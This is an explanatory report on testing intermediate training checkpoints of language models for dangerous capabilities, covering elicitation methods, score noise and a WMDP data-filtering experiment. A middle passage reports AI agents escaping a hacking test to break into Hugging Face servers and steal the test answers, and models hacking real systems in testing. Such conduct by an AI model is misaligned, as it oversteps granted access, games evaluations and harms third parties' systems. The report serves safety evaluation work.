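# Detecting dangerous AI capabilities in training checkpoints before post-training

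## What is a mid-training checkpoint, and what would a reviewer look for in it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its response to a prompt depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps over weeks or months. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. AI companies also call it a snapshot in their safety documents.

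Much of the testing for dangerous abilities happens late, on a model that is nearly ready for release. If a checkpoint saved weeks earlier already showed an ability to help with a biological weapon or break into computer networks, the developer, or a regulator with the right to inspect it, could act before the model was finished. Whether such signs appear in a checkpoint, and whether anyone could interpret them, depends on which stage of training supplies which part of the ability.

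### One training run in order

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published its data, code, intermediate checkpoints and a calendar of the work. The larger version has 32 billion weights. Its training began with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token in a passage and the training software adjusts the weights to make the true token more likely. The team repeated this over 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, which took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and another 35 days on 1,024.

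In the mid-training stage, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected math and code problems, question-and-answer data, examples of instruction following, and written-out reasoning. They ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights, which took about a day and a half in total. They then spent one more day training on long documents, which increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. Around day 47 the team had a base model, meaning one that only continues text. When given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style.

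Post-training took the Olmo team about nine more days. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples of good answers. Next came preference tuning, in which the team showed the model pairs of answers and trained it to favor the better one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems, and training strengthened whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The finished model was ready for evaluation roughly 56 days after the start. The team later continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, so a developer can choose how long post-training lasts and can resume it after release.

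A company that sells its models then has its own staff use them, for instance to write code or run experiments, before giving the public access. Some models stay inside the company permanently.

The largest commercial models go through the same stages in the same order, as far as outsiders can tell. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) that frontier models, both general and specialized, now include a mid-training stage. The token counts and dates from *Olmo 3* do not apply to these models. The developers of GLM-5, a large Chinese model, reported about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, roughly fifteen times as many as Olmo 3 received.

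Mid-training data has also changed. A tenth of NVIDIA's blend consists of agent traces, which are records of AI systems using tools to do jobs such as fixing software, and most of the rest is real software-engineering data. Training on 500 billion tokens of this blend raised a model's score on a multi-language programming benchmark from 55.8 to 62.8 percent, measured after identical fine-tuning. A base model from such a run has therefore trained on many transcripts of agents at work before anyone has trained it to be an agent, which makes post-training a less clear dividing line than its name suggests.

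### What the saved file holds

A full checkpoint contains the model's weights and the extra data a developer needs to resume training exactly where it stopped. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from crashes in training, describes a common setup that stores 2 bytes per weight for the working copy, plus 12 bytes for a more precise copy and two running statistics used by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The total is 14 bytes per weight, or 448 gigabytes for a model of Olmo 3's size. The working copy takes up only 64 gigabytes of that, and it is all a reviewer needs to test the model or a thief needs to run it.

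Developers save many checkpoints mainly because training runs can fail. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes hardware failures, software bugs and timeouts as statistically inevitable at scale, and cites a reported failure rate of 43.4 percent for Alibaba's Unicron training. Teams also use checkpoints to merge models from different points in a run or to start separate fine-tuning runs. For these purposes, a team may save as often as every training step. The first *OLMo* (2024) release included more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps. A regulator could therefore examine unfinished models without asking developers to save extra checkpoints, unless the developers had deleted old ones to free up storage. Storing 500 full checkpoints at 448 gigabytes each would take 224 terabytes.

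### Two meanings of "mid-training"

The term "mid-training" causes confusion, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still has no standard definition. That paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practice and describes three ingredients: better data, a changed schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and longer context. The learning rate usually falls during this stage, though NVIDIA's team held it constant after a short warm-up.

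In ordinary English, "mid-training" means partway through training, but it is also the name of a specific stage. The two senses can refer to quite different models. The midpoint of the Olmo 3 training calendar was day 28, well into pretraining, while the mid-training stage began around day 45. A rule that called for review of "the mid-training checkpoint" could mean either one.

It is clearer to call the phase the "mid-training stage" and any copy of the model saved before training ends an "intermediate checkpoint." The question of early warning applies to every checkpoint saved before post-training, from the first days of pretraining to the completed base model.

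### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. Companies have come to list much the same ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threats that recur most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

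Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon by using the model in place of a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

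OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, including cybersecurity and AI research. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework's criteria for its "High" level. A model qualifies in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It qualifies in AI research if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

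Anthropic sets a higher bar for automated research. The bar is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. Testing a checkpoint can't reveal that doubling, which is a fact about the industry, so a reviewer would have to use the replacement criterion or look for some weaker sign of it.

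### Knowing, doing one step, finishing the job

These thresholds mostly describe what a model can help someone accomplish from start to finish, but tests often measure something narrower. A model may have *knowledge*, meaning it can state a fact or pick the right answer about how a virus spreads. It may have *skill at a single step*, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or exploiting one flaw in a program. Or it may be capable of *reliable execution of a long task*, which means choosing the steps, carrying them out in order, noticing what went wrong, and continuing.

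*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes methods that roughly follow this division. Question sets test knowledge. "Bottleneck" tests check for one ability that experts think an attacker needs in order to succeed. Threat simulations run a large part of the attack from end to end, for example by comparing novices who have the model with novices who do not.

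Success at one level is a poor predictor of success at the next, because small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will complete a fifty-step job with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 percent. At 99 percent per step, the figure is about 60 percent. Real agents catch some of their errors, and real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are not forecasts. But a gain that looks trivial on a test of single steps can separate a model that nearly always fails at long jobs from one that succeeds more often than not.

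The level that matters also depends on the threat. In biology, knowledge and troubleshooting may be enough to make a model dangerous, because a person with a laboratory can do the physical work and persist where the model can't. In automated hacking, the model has to do everything itself. The biological danger is therefore probably easier to see in a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of text but has had little training in carrying out tasks.

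### Ability and inclination

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone elicits its best performance, and its tendencies, or propensities, are what it does by default. Anthropic treats the two separately when it considers whether an AI system might sabotage the company's own work. In its view, a developer could argue for safety by showing either that the model is unable to commit serious sabotage unnoticed or that it is not inclined to deceive. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, also lists capabilities and propensities as separate things to evaluate.

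In a checkpoint from before post-training, a model's capabilities are more useful to examine than its default behavior. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, so a base model's default behavior is a poor guide to the assistant's. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model lacks a capability, and someone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra fine-tuning. Results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries, and OpenAI regards any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. A missed danger occurs when the reviewer clears a checkpoint whose finished version turns out to be dangerous, either because elicitation was weak or because post-training added an ability the checkpoint did not yet have. A false alarm occurs when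 the reviewer raises a warning but the finished model never reaches the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a danger is worse than doing additional testing, and that developers may therefore lean toward testing too many models. That is sensible when a false alarm leads only to another week of tests. The decision would be harder for a regulator whose alarm could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Thresholds still require judgment. For example, OpenAI announced that one of its models might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High", because it could not rule this out.

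Lead time is the interval between a warning and the moment someone can use or steal the capability. For Olmo 3, a warning based on tests of the completed base model would have come about nine days before the final model was finished. There might be no lead time against theft, because a thief can take the checkpoint on the day of the warning.

### The case for looking before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing a powerful AI model just before release is too late to address some of its risks. That timing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model, working as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly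 even during training. METR adds that theft is the hardest of these to undo, because a company can withdraw a product or halt internal use, but someone can steal the weights for as long as the company stores them, even if training has stopped.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped their environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that took effect only when a company planned a launch would not have covered it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers, and Anthropic and Meta said soon afterward that their models had also hacked real systems in testing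 before release.

Testimony from people close to the companies suggests the same, but in less detail. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often not put safeguards on the models they use internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who worry that the gap between what the models can do and what people can control is growing.

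All of this supports testing before *release*, but testing before *post-training* needs a further argument. The models that broke into Hugging Face were agents that could carry out long chains of actions, so they were almost certainly well past the base-model stage, and the incident doesn't show whether their base checkpoints would have given any warning. METR asks, as a minimum, for tests before widespread internal use, which a company could satisfy by testing a finished model. An employee with bad intentions would also normally prefer the finished model, and a base model that only continues text is unlikely to sabotage anything.

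Theft is the danger that arises earliest in training. Someone who stole Olmo 3's base model on day 47 would have skipped most of the work and, with some expertise and hardware, could have done the post-training themselves and left out the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point. It says that abilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated attackers could pose a risk during training if the weights leaked, whereas misuse by people with few resources mostly becomes a risk only after wide release. Some developers are trying out evaluations on snapshots close to the finished model, but the Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

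## How can an unfinished model be tested?

Most tests of dangerous capabilities only work on a finished assistant. The tester gives the model a question or task in a chat format, the model answers or starts running commands, and a program or an expert grades the result. A base model has had little or no training in any of this, and does not always continue a question with an answer. *No Second Run* (2026) describes an early pilot version of 801-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, that was asked to recommend something for dinner. It instead wrote out a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense and tried to solve it. The developers traced this behavior to badly filtered training data, but any base model can go off topic in a similar way.

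A grader can mark an unfinished model's answer wrong even when the model knows the subject. The problem is worse in agent tests, which run the model inside a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The scaffold accepts only commands in an exact format, so a model that never learned the format scores zero even if it knows how the attack being tested works.

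Checkpoints are hard to compare because models get better at taking tests as training goes on. The mid-training stage of LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models, mixed ordinary text with a large collection of instructions and responses. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), scores on some tests, including grade-school math and reading comprehension, jumped as soon as that stage began. Part of the jump probably came from the model learning what an answer looks like. The math score later sank and then recovered in post-training, and its developers suspect that the model had temporarily adapted to the new data without losing mathematical ability. A reviewer comparing checkpoints from before and after such a change could easily mistake a difference in test-taking for a difference in ability.

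### Comparing the probabilities of answers

The method that takes the least compute is to give the model a question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The model doesn't have to write anything, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *OLMES* (2024), a testing standard for language models, defines two ways to do this. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with labels, and the tester compares the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the full answers as continuations of it, usually with a correction for length because longer answers are less probable.

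A four-option multiple-choice question takes at most four short passes through the network, and nobody has to grade the answers. Such questions also work early in training, when tests that require the model to write solutions or code tend to give little useful signal.

The format matters a great deal, however. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that smaller base models need the cloze format, while larger ones can handle labels. According to a table in *OPEN-1B* (2026), one of the OLMo 2 models, with a billion weights, scored 26.9 percent in the label format on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, after 4 trillion tokens of training. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The same checkpoint scored 50.1 on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words, so it had clearly learned many facts. The trivia questions are easier than the exam, and the two scores are not directly comparable,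 but a reviewer who saw only the MMLU score would conclude that the model knew almost nothing. A reviewer who made the same mistake with a multiple-choice virology test would clear a checkpoint that deserved a closer look.

Frontier models are far larger, so their later checkpoints should have no trouble with answer labels, though their early ones might. Even for a large model, picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it, and doing either doesn't show that the model could carry out a long task.

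A variant of the method drops the wrong answers and measures only the probability the model assigns to the correct one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI use a version called bits-per-byte, which is the negative logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the answer in bytes. A lower number means the model assigns the answer a higher probability for its length. This gives a continuous score even on problems the model still fails every time, such as writing a working program. But the score also depends on wording, so a model that has learned a fact but would phrase it differently scores worse than one that has memorized the sentence.

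### Showing the format by example

Testers usually get a written answer from a base model by starting the prompt with several solved problems in the same layout and putting the new problem last, so that the model continues the pattern. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights and tested its checkpoints on grade-school math. The checkpoints could not reliably follow an instruction to answer a question, so the team put eight solved problems before each new one. Eight gave the best scores of the numbers they tried.

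Prompting a model with worked examples takes more compute than comparing probabilities, because the model has to read a long prompt and write a whole solution, often hundreds of tokens long. But it shows whether the model can work through several steps. The score depends on which examples the tester picked, and the examples can reveal part of the method as well as the format.

Length is a more basic obstacle for agent tasks. The agent records used to train 801-30B average about 91,000 tokens each. LLM-jp-4 processed at most 4,096 tokens at a time during pretraining, and Olmo 3 could handle about 8,000 until its final day of base training. Checkpoints like these can't read even one complete agent example, let alone eight. Until a developer has trained the model on long documents, which tends to happen near the end, testers have to use shorter pieces of the task. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on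 another open model, describes a suite of "atomic" capability tests built for quick feedback during development.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

A model that solves a problem one time in eight will usually look incapable if the tester tries once. The standard remedy is to let it try many times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The tester runs n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the number c that succeed, and computes

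pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. With 8 attempts and 1 success, pass@1 is 1 − 7/8, or 12.5 percent. For pass@4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts from the eight, and 35 of them leave out the successful one, so the result is 50 percent.

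The formula with C is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Raising the observed failure rate, 7/8, to the fourth power and subtracting the result from 1 is simpler, but it gives a pass@4 of only 41 percent and is too low on average. A single estimate from the unbiased formula can still be far off. One success in eight attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to just over 50 percent, so testers average over many problems.

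Repeated attempts can reveal ability that a single answer misses. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models in different ways and ranked them before and after giving them all the same fine-tuning. When the first ranking used each model's single most likely answer, half of the 66 pairs swapped places after fine-tuning, so it predicted the later order of a pair no better than chance. When it used pass@16, which measures whether any of 16 attempts succeeds, only 15 pairs swapped. Twelve models with 243 million active weights each are weak evidence about frontier models, but the direction of the result makes sense, because training can make a rare success more common and pass@16 picks up rare successes. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, track the difference between pass@16 and pass@1 across checkpoints for much the same reason.

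The method is unreliable on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 68 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in four tries. Wang and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked training progress, on a scale where 1 means that every later checkpoint beat every earlier one and 0 means no relation. The figure for a Chinese knowledge exam fell from 0.91 with single answers to 0.30 with four tries (pass@4).

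How well pass@k measures danger depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone using a model to break into a computer can run all sixteen attempts and see which one gets in, so pass@16 is close to the right measure. But pass@16 exaggerates the threat from someone with sixteen recipes for growing a virus, because they have to test the recipes in a laboratory, which is expensive.

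Repeated failures are also weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than they seem. If a model fails all 8 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 31 percent per attempt, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes about 300 failed attempts on the same task. For a hacking task that runs for hours, these repeated attempts become the main expense of testing.

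### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The 8-billion-weight LLM-jp-4 model has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To test whether a checkpoint can distinguish vulnerable code from safe code, for example, a tester would collect and label programs of both kinds, run them through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe on part of the collection to predict the label. If the probe then does well on programs it was not trained on, the model's activations contain information about the vulnerability, even if its written output would never mention it.

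The test takes little computation because the model only has to read each example once. Most of the work is labeling the examples, which requires experts for biology or hacking. The tester also needs the model's weights, because a chat window doesn't expose its activations.

Probes can overstate what a model has learned. With 4,096 inputs and a few hundred examples, a classifier can rely on almost any difference between the two groups, such as the length of the programs or the style of the projects they came from. As controls, the tester can train a second probe on shuffled labels and a third on the activations of a network with random weights. If either does nearly as well on unseen examples, the first probe's result is weak evidence about the checkpoint. A poor result is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

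Even a sound positive result from a probe shows only that the model's internal representations contain the information. They can encode that a piece of code is flawed even when the model can't exploit the flaw. For early warning, a probe is best suited to choosing which checkpoints to put through a more resource-intensive test.

### Fine-tuning every checkpoint on the same data

The most direct way to test a checkpoint that hasn't been trained to answer questions is to train it a little first. The tester copies the checkpoint, fine-tunes the copy on a small fixed dataset of questions and good answers, and tests the result like an ordinary assistant. Because every checkpoint gets the same dataset, differences in the final scores should come from the checkpoints. The developers of 801-30B did this with about 6.3 billion tokens of math, science, code and instruction-following data, and found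 that scores after tuning could keep rising while the untuned scores looked flat.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also supports this idea, known as "train-before-test". Two math benchmarks ranked the models quite differently when the models were tested as they were, but the rankings agreed much better after every model had been trained on the task. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from how familiar each model was with each type of test.

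Fine-tuning takes much more computation than any of the methods above. Sixteen attempts at each of a thousand problems, at 500 tokens per attempt, come to 8 million tokens. A fine-tuning dataset of 6.3 billion tokens is about 800 times as large, and training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model. Still, one pass through that dataset is only about 0.05 percent of the 11.8 trillion tokens that 801-30B trained on.

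Testing a checkpoint after fine-tuning can overstate what it could already do, because the fine-tuning data may teach the ability that the tester wants to detect. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning and testing a much earlier checkpoint in the same way. If it gets a similar score, the ability probably came from the data. The test can also understate what the finished model will be able to do, because a short fine-tuning run may bring out far less than full post-training would.

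Results can also depend on the random seed. The 801-30B team did not repeat its fine-tuning with different seeds, and it warns against reading much into small differences between neighboring checkpoints. Bansal and colleagues tried the related approach of applying reinforcement learning directly to very early checkpoints, and with some seeds the scores did not improve. The results they report for those checkpoints come from runs that worked. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what is possible, but a reviewer with the budget for only one run per checkpoint might have used a seed that failed and seen no improvement.

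Fine-tuning a checkpoint on general instruction data may not bring out dangerous capabilities such as hacking, so a serious test would require fine-tuning on examples of hacking. The tuned copy could then be more dangerous than the original checkpoint, and the developer would have to guard it more closely.

### Why a high learning rate lowers the score

All of these methods can also underrate a checkpoint because it was saved while the learning rate was high. The learning rate is high for most of a run, which makes each adjustment to the weights large. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares the effect to movement through a river valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. Large steps carry the weights downstream, which is lasting progress, but also throw them from one wall to the other. A checkpoint saved at a random moment is usually somewhere up a wall. Lowering the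 learning rate shrinks the steps, and the weights settle toward the floor.

A developer can find out how good a model would be if its training were finished early, without ending the main run. The LLM-jp-4 team kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. When it wanted a finished checkpoint, it copied the model and trained the copy further while lowering the rate to zero, and the main run continued unchanged. The team made three such branches of the 8-billion-weight model, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores in each branch rose quickly as soon as the rate began to fall. Each branch took 100,000 training steps, or about 210 billion tokens, which is 2 percent of the model's pretraining.

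*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 120 billion weights, measures the effect. Instead of running separate branches, the team averaged the weights of recent checkpoints, in proportions chosen to imitate a falling learning rate. In the river picture, the average of many points on opposite walls lies near the floor. Over most of the 25-trillion-token run, the averaged models beat the ordinary checkpoints by 2 to 4 percentage points on the mean of twelve benchmarks. Most of that gap closed when the team lowered the actual learning rate over the last 5 trillion tokens, as expected if large steps had been holding back the ordinary checkpoints. NVIDIA estimates that separate branches could have used about 4 trillion tokens, or 16 percent of the pretraining budget.

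The figure of 2 to 4 points is slightly high because NVIDIA tried three averaging windows at each checkpoint and reported the best. It is also a mean over tests of general knowledge, common sense, math and short programs. LLM-jp-4 improved most on step-by-step reasoning and math when its learning rate fell, so scores on long tasks might rise by more than the mean. Neither report includes tests of hacking or biology.

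It isn't clear how much of the gain from a branch is ability already hidden in the checkpoint and how much is new learning, because the copy trains on billions of extra tokens while its learning rate falls. NVIDIA's averaging involved no extra training, so at least those 2 to 4 points came from weights that already existed. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) looked for changes inside models as the learning rate fell but reached no useful conclusion about them. The distinction hardly matters to a reviewer worried about theft, since a capable thief could also average the weights or train them further.

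Averaging requires several consecutive checkpoints, and branching requires suitable training data and a lot of hardware. A reviewer who has only one set of weights can do neither, and should assume that the score is a few points low. Some developers lower the learning rate gradually across the entire run, on a schedule fixed in advance. Their intermediate checkpoints already have some of the improvement that comes from lowering the rate. The amount depends on the planned length of the run, so two checkpoints with the same number of training tokens may not be comparable.

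### Taking the best score over several protocols

A test protocol is the set of choices behind a score: the format of the question, the number of worked examples, whether the model writes an answer or the tester compares probabilities, and how the grader extracts the answer. A protocol that suits one checkpoint may not suit the next. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the 801-30B team tried having the model continue a bare function header after three worked examples. It also tried written instructions, with three examples or none, and with the header filled in or left for the model to write. The protocols' ranking by score changed during pretraining.

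The team therefore ran every available protocol on each checkpoint and kept the highest score for each benchmark. The Allen Institute does the same on a smaller scale, testing base models in both the label and cloze formats and reporting the better result. This is the right rule for finding out what a model can do, because a failure may come from the protocol, but a success that guessing can't explain has to come from the model.

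Taking the highest score from several protocols overstates a model's ability on average, because each score is noisy. If six protocols measure the same ability and each has an independent error of about 1 point, the highest score will be roughly 1.3 points too high. The bias is larger on a test of a hundred four-option questions. A model that guesses at random will average 25 percent, but its best result from six independent runs will be about 30 percent, which looks like some knowledge of the subject. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the protocol on one half of the questions and scoring the model on the other half.

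### Noise between neighboring checkpoints

Scores also move up and down from one checkpoint to the next with no real change in ability. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, and its signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of comparable models, both divided by the average score. Benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio can distinguish better models from worse ones.

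For small models trained on 100 billion tokens, the ratio was 27.9 on trivia questions and 9.8 on MMLU, but 2.0 on a set of short programming problems and 1.2 on grade-school math. On the math problems, the gap between the best and worst of 25 models was barely larger than one model's normal variation in score. Replacing the usual pass-or-fail score with bits-per-byte raised the programming ratio to 41.8 and the math ratio to 7.0. At that scale, pass-or-fail scoring tracks growth in knowledge fairly well but growth in skill badly. If the same holds for early checkpoints of frontier models, weapons-related knowledge would be easier to track than hacking skill. However, larger models do solve programming and math problems like these, so their ratios may be quite different.

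Developers often drop noisy benchmarks. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes the small Hindi model LilMoo, checked ten benchmarks for steadiness across checkpoints and kept the ones that rose smoothly. That makes sense for choosing training data, but in a review of dangerous capabilities it could remove the tests that matter, because difficult tasks with rare successes are noisy by nature. The average score on forty hacking tasks, each attempted once with an even chance of success, has a standard error of about 8 percentage points from luck alone.

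Averaging over checkpoints is the better remedy. Heineman and colleagues compared partly trained models and found that averaging scores over several checkpoints predicted more reliably which model would finish ahead, at almost any point in the run. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of five recent checkpoints and also used pass@16. On four math and programming benchmarks, the share of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scored higher rose from about 83 to about 90 percent for their largest model.

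Noise is a particular problem for a rule that triggers an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. If a model's true score is two standard deviations below the threshold, a single test has a 2 percent chance of crossing it by luck. Over thirty checkpoints, the chance that at least one crosses is about 50 percent if the errors are independent. A rule based on the average of the last five checkpoints would almost never give a false alarm in this example, but it would react a little later to a real rise. NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, so five of them cover 125 billion tokens, or half a percent of its run.

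## When does knowledge useful for weapons appear?

Knowledge useful for weapons should appear before other dangerous capabilities, since a model learns most of its facts about viruses and toxins before post-training. If so, a reviewer could find this knowledge in a base model, and perhaps in much earlier checkpoints. The evidence about base models is good, though it comes from small ones, and there is almost no evidence about earlier checkpoints.

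### What the WMDP quiz measures

Researchers usually measure this kind of knowledge with a four-option multiple-choice test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first mapped how a language model might help at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker might face. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. An early version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, of which *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

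WMDP covers knowledge close to the most dangerous facts, such as earlier steps in the same research or single components of a weapon, because publishing questions about the dangerous facts themselves would help attackers. One biology question is about which viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher would know. WMDP is useful only if models that know these nearby facts also tend to know the dangerous ones.

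Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one that does well may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. Some questions cover laboratory technique, but picking the right answer from four options doesn't show that a model could help a beginner work out why a cell culture keeps dying.

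The quiz also has flaws as a test of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. When they showed three language models the four options without the question, each model picked the right answer at least half the time. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, leaving a more robust set of 868, and made another set of 1,076 questions for the cloze format, in which the model never sees the options together. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of the 128 cybersecurity questions in a hand-checked sample don't test dangerous knowledge.

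### Training the same model without the biology

*Deep Ignorance* aimed to make open models safer, but it is also the best evidence on where the knowledge comes from. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. Half of the mid-training data was more web text, and the rest was mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions. One run took about five days on 128 GPUs. The team did no post-training, so the scores are for base models.

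To build the filter, the team used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on WMDP's biology topics. A second check left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong version removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.4 percent of the mid-training documents. The weak version did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it removed only the flagged documents that a small classifier classified as similar to the papers on dangerous topics, about 5 percent of that stage's documents. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

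| Training data | All biology questions | Robust set | Cloze set | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on each test. The filters removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the cloze questions, but about half of it on the robust multiple-choice questions. Some of the remaining margin is probably skill at answering multiple-choice questions. When the team perturbed the models' activations to draw out correct answers, the multiple-choice scores rose but the cloze scores did not. The team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options.

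Removing the data gives causal evidence because the team changed the text and kept the model, the training method and the number of tokens the same. Comparing existing models can't do this, because a model trained on more virology papers has usually trained on more of everything and may do better on the quiz through better reasoning. In this experiment, general knowledge barely changed while the biology score fell by more than ten points. Filtering might also have lowered the score by removing practice with multiple-choice questions, so the team fine-tuned an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

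The experiment shows less precisely which text matters. The team took its filter terms from the same collection of papers that WMDP's writers had used for their questions, so the filter suited this test unusually well. The terms also include ordinary ones, such as "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase", a light-producing protein common in laboratory work. The knowledge evidently came from a broad range of biology writing rather than a few dangerous documents that a developer could find and delete.

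The experiment also doesn't show when the models learned the hazardous material. Every filtered model in the published comparison was trained on filtered data in both pretraining and mid-training, so the scores can't show which stage supplied more of the knowledge. This matters because academic papers made up 23 percent of the mid-training data, and the team chose this mixture partly to raise the biology score of its unfiltered model. A developer who saves scientific papers for the end could add much hazardous knowledge in the last few days of base training, and a review that stopped before then would miss it.

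### Putting the knowledge back

Knowledge that has only become hard to reach should return after a little fine-tuning, while a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from scratch. The team tested which was true of its models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's own collection of 24,453 papers, the best possible study material for this quiz. The longest attack took 17 hours on two GPUs and ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of what the models had originally trained on.

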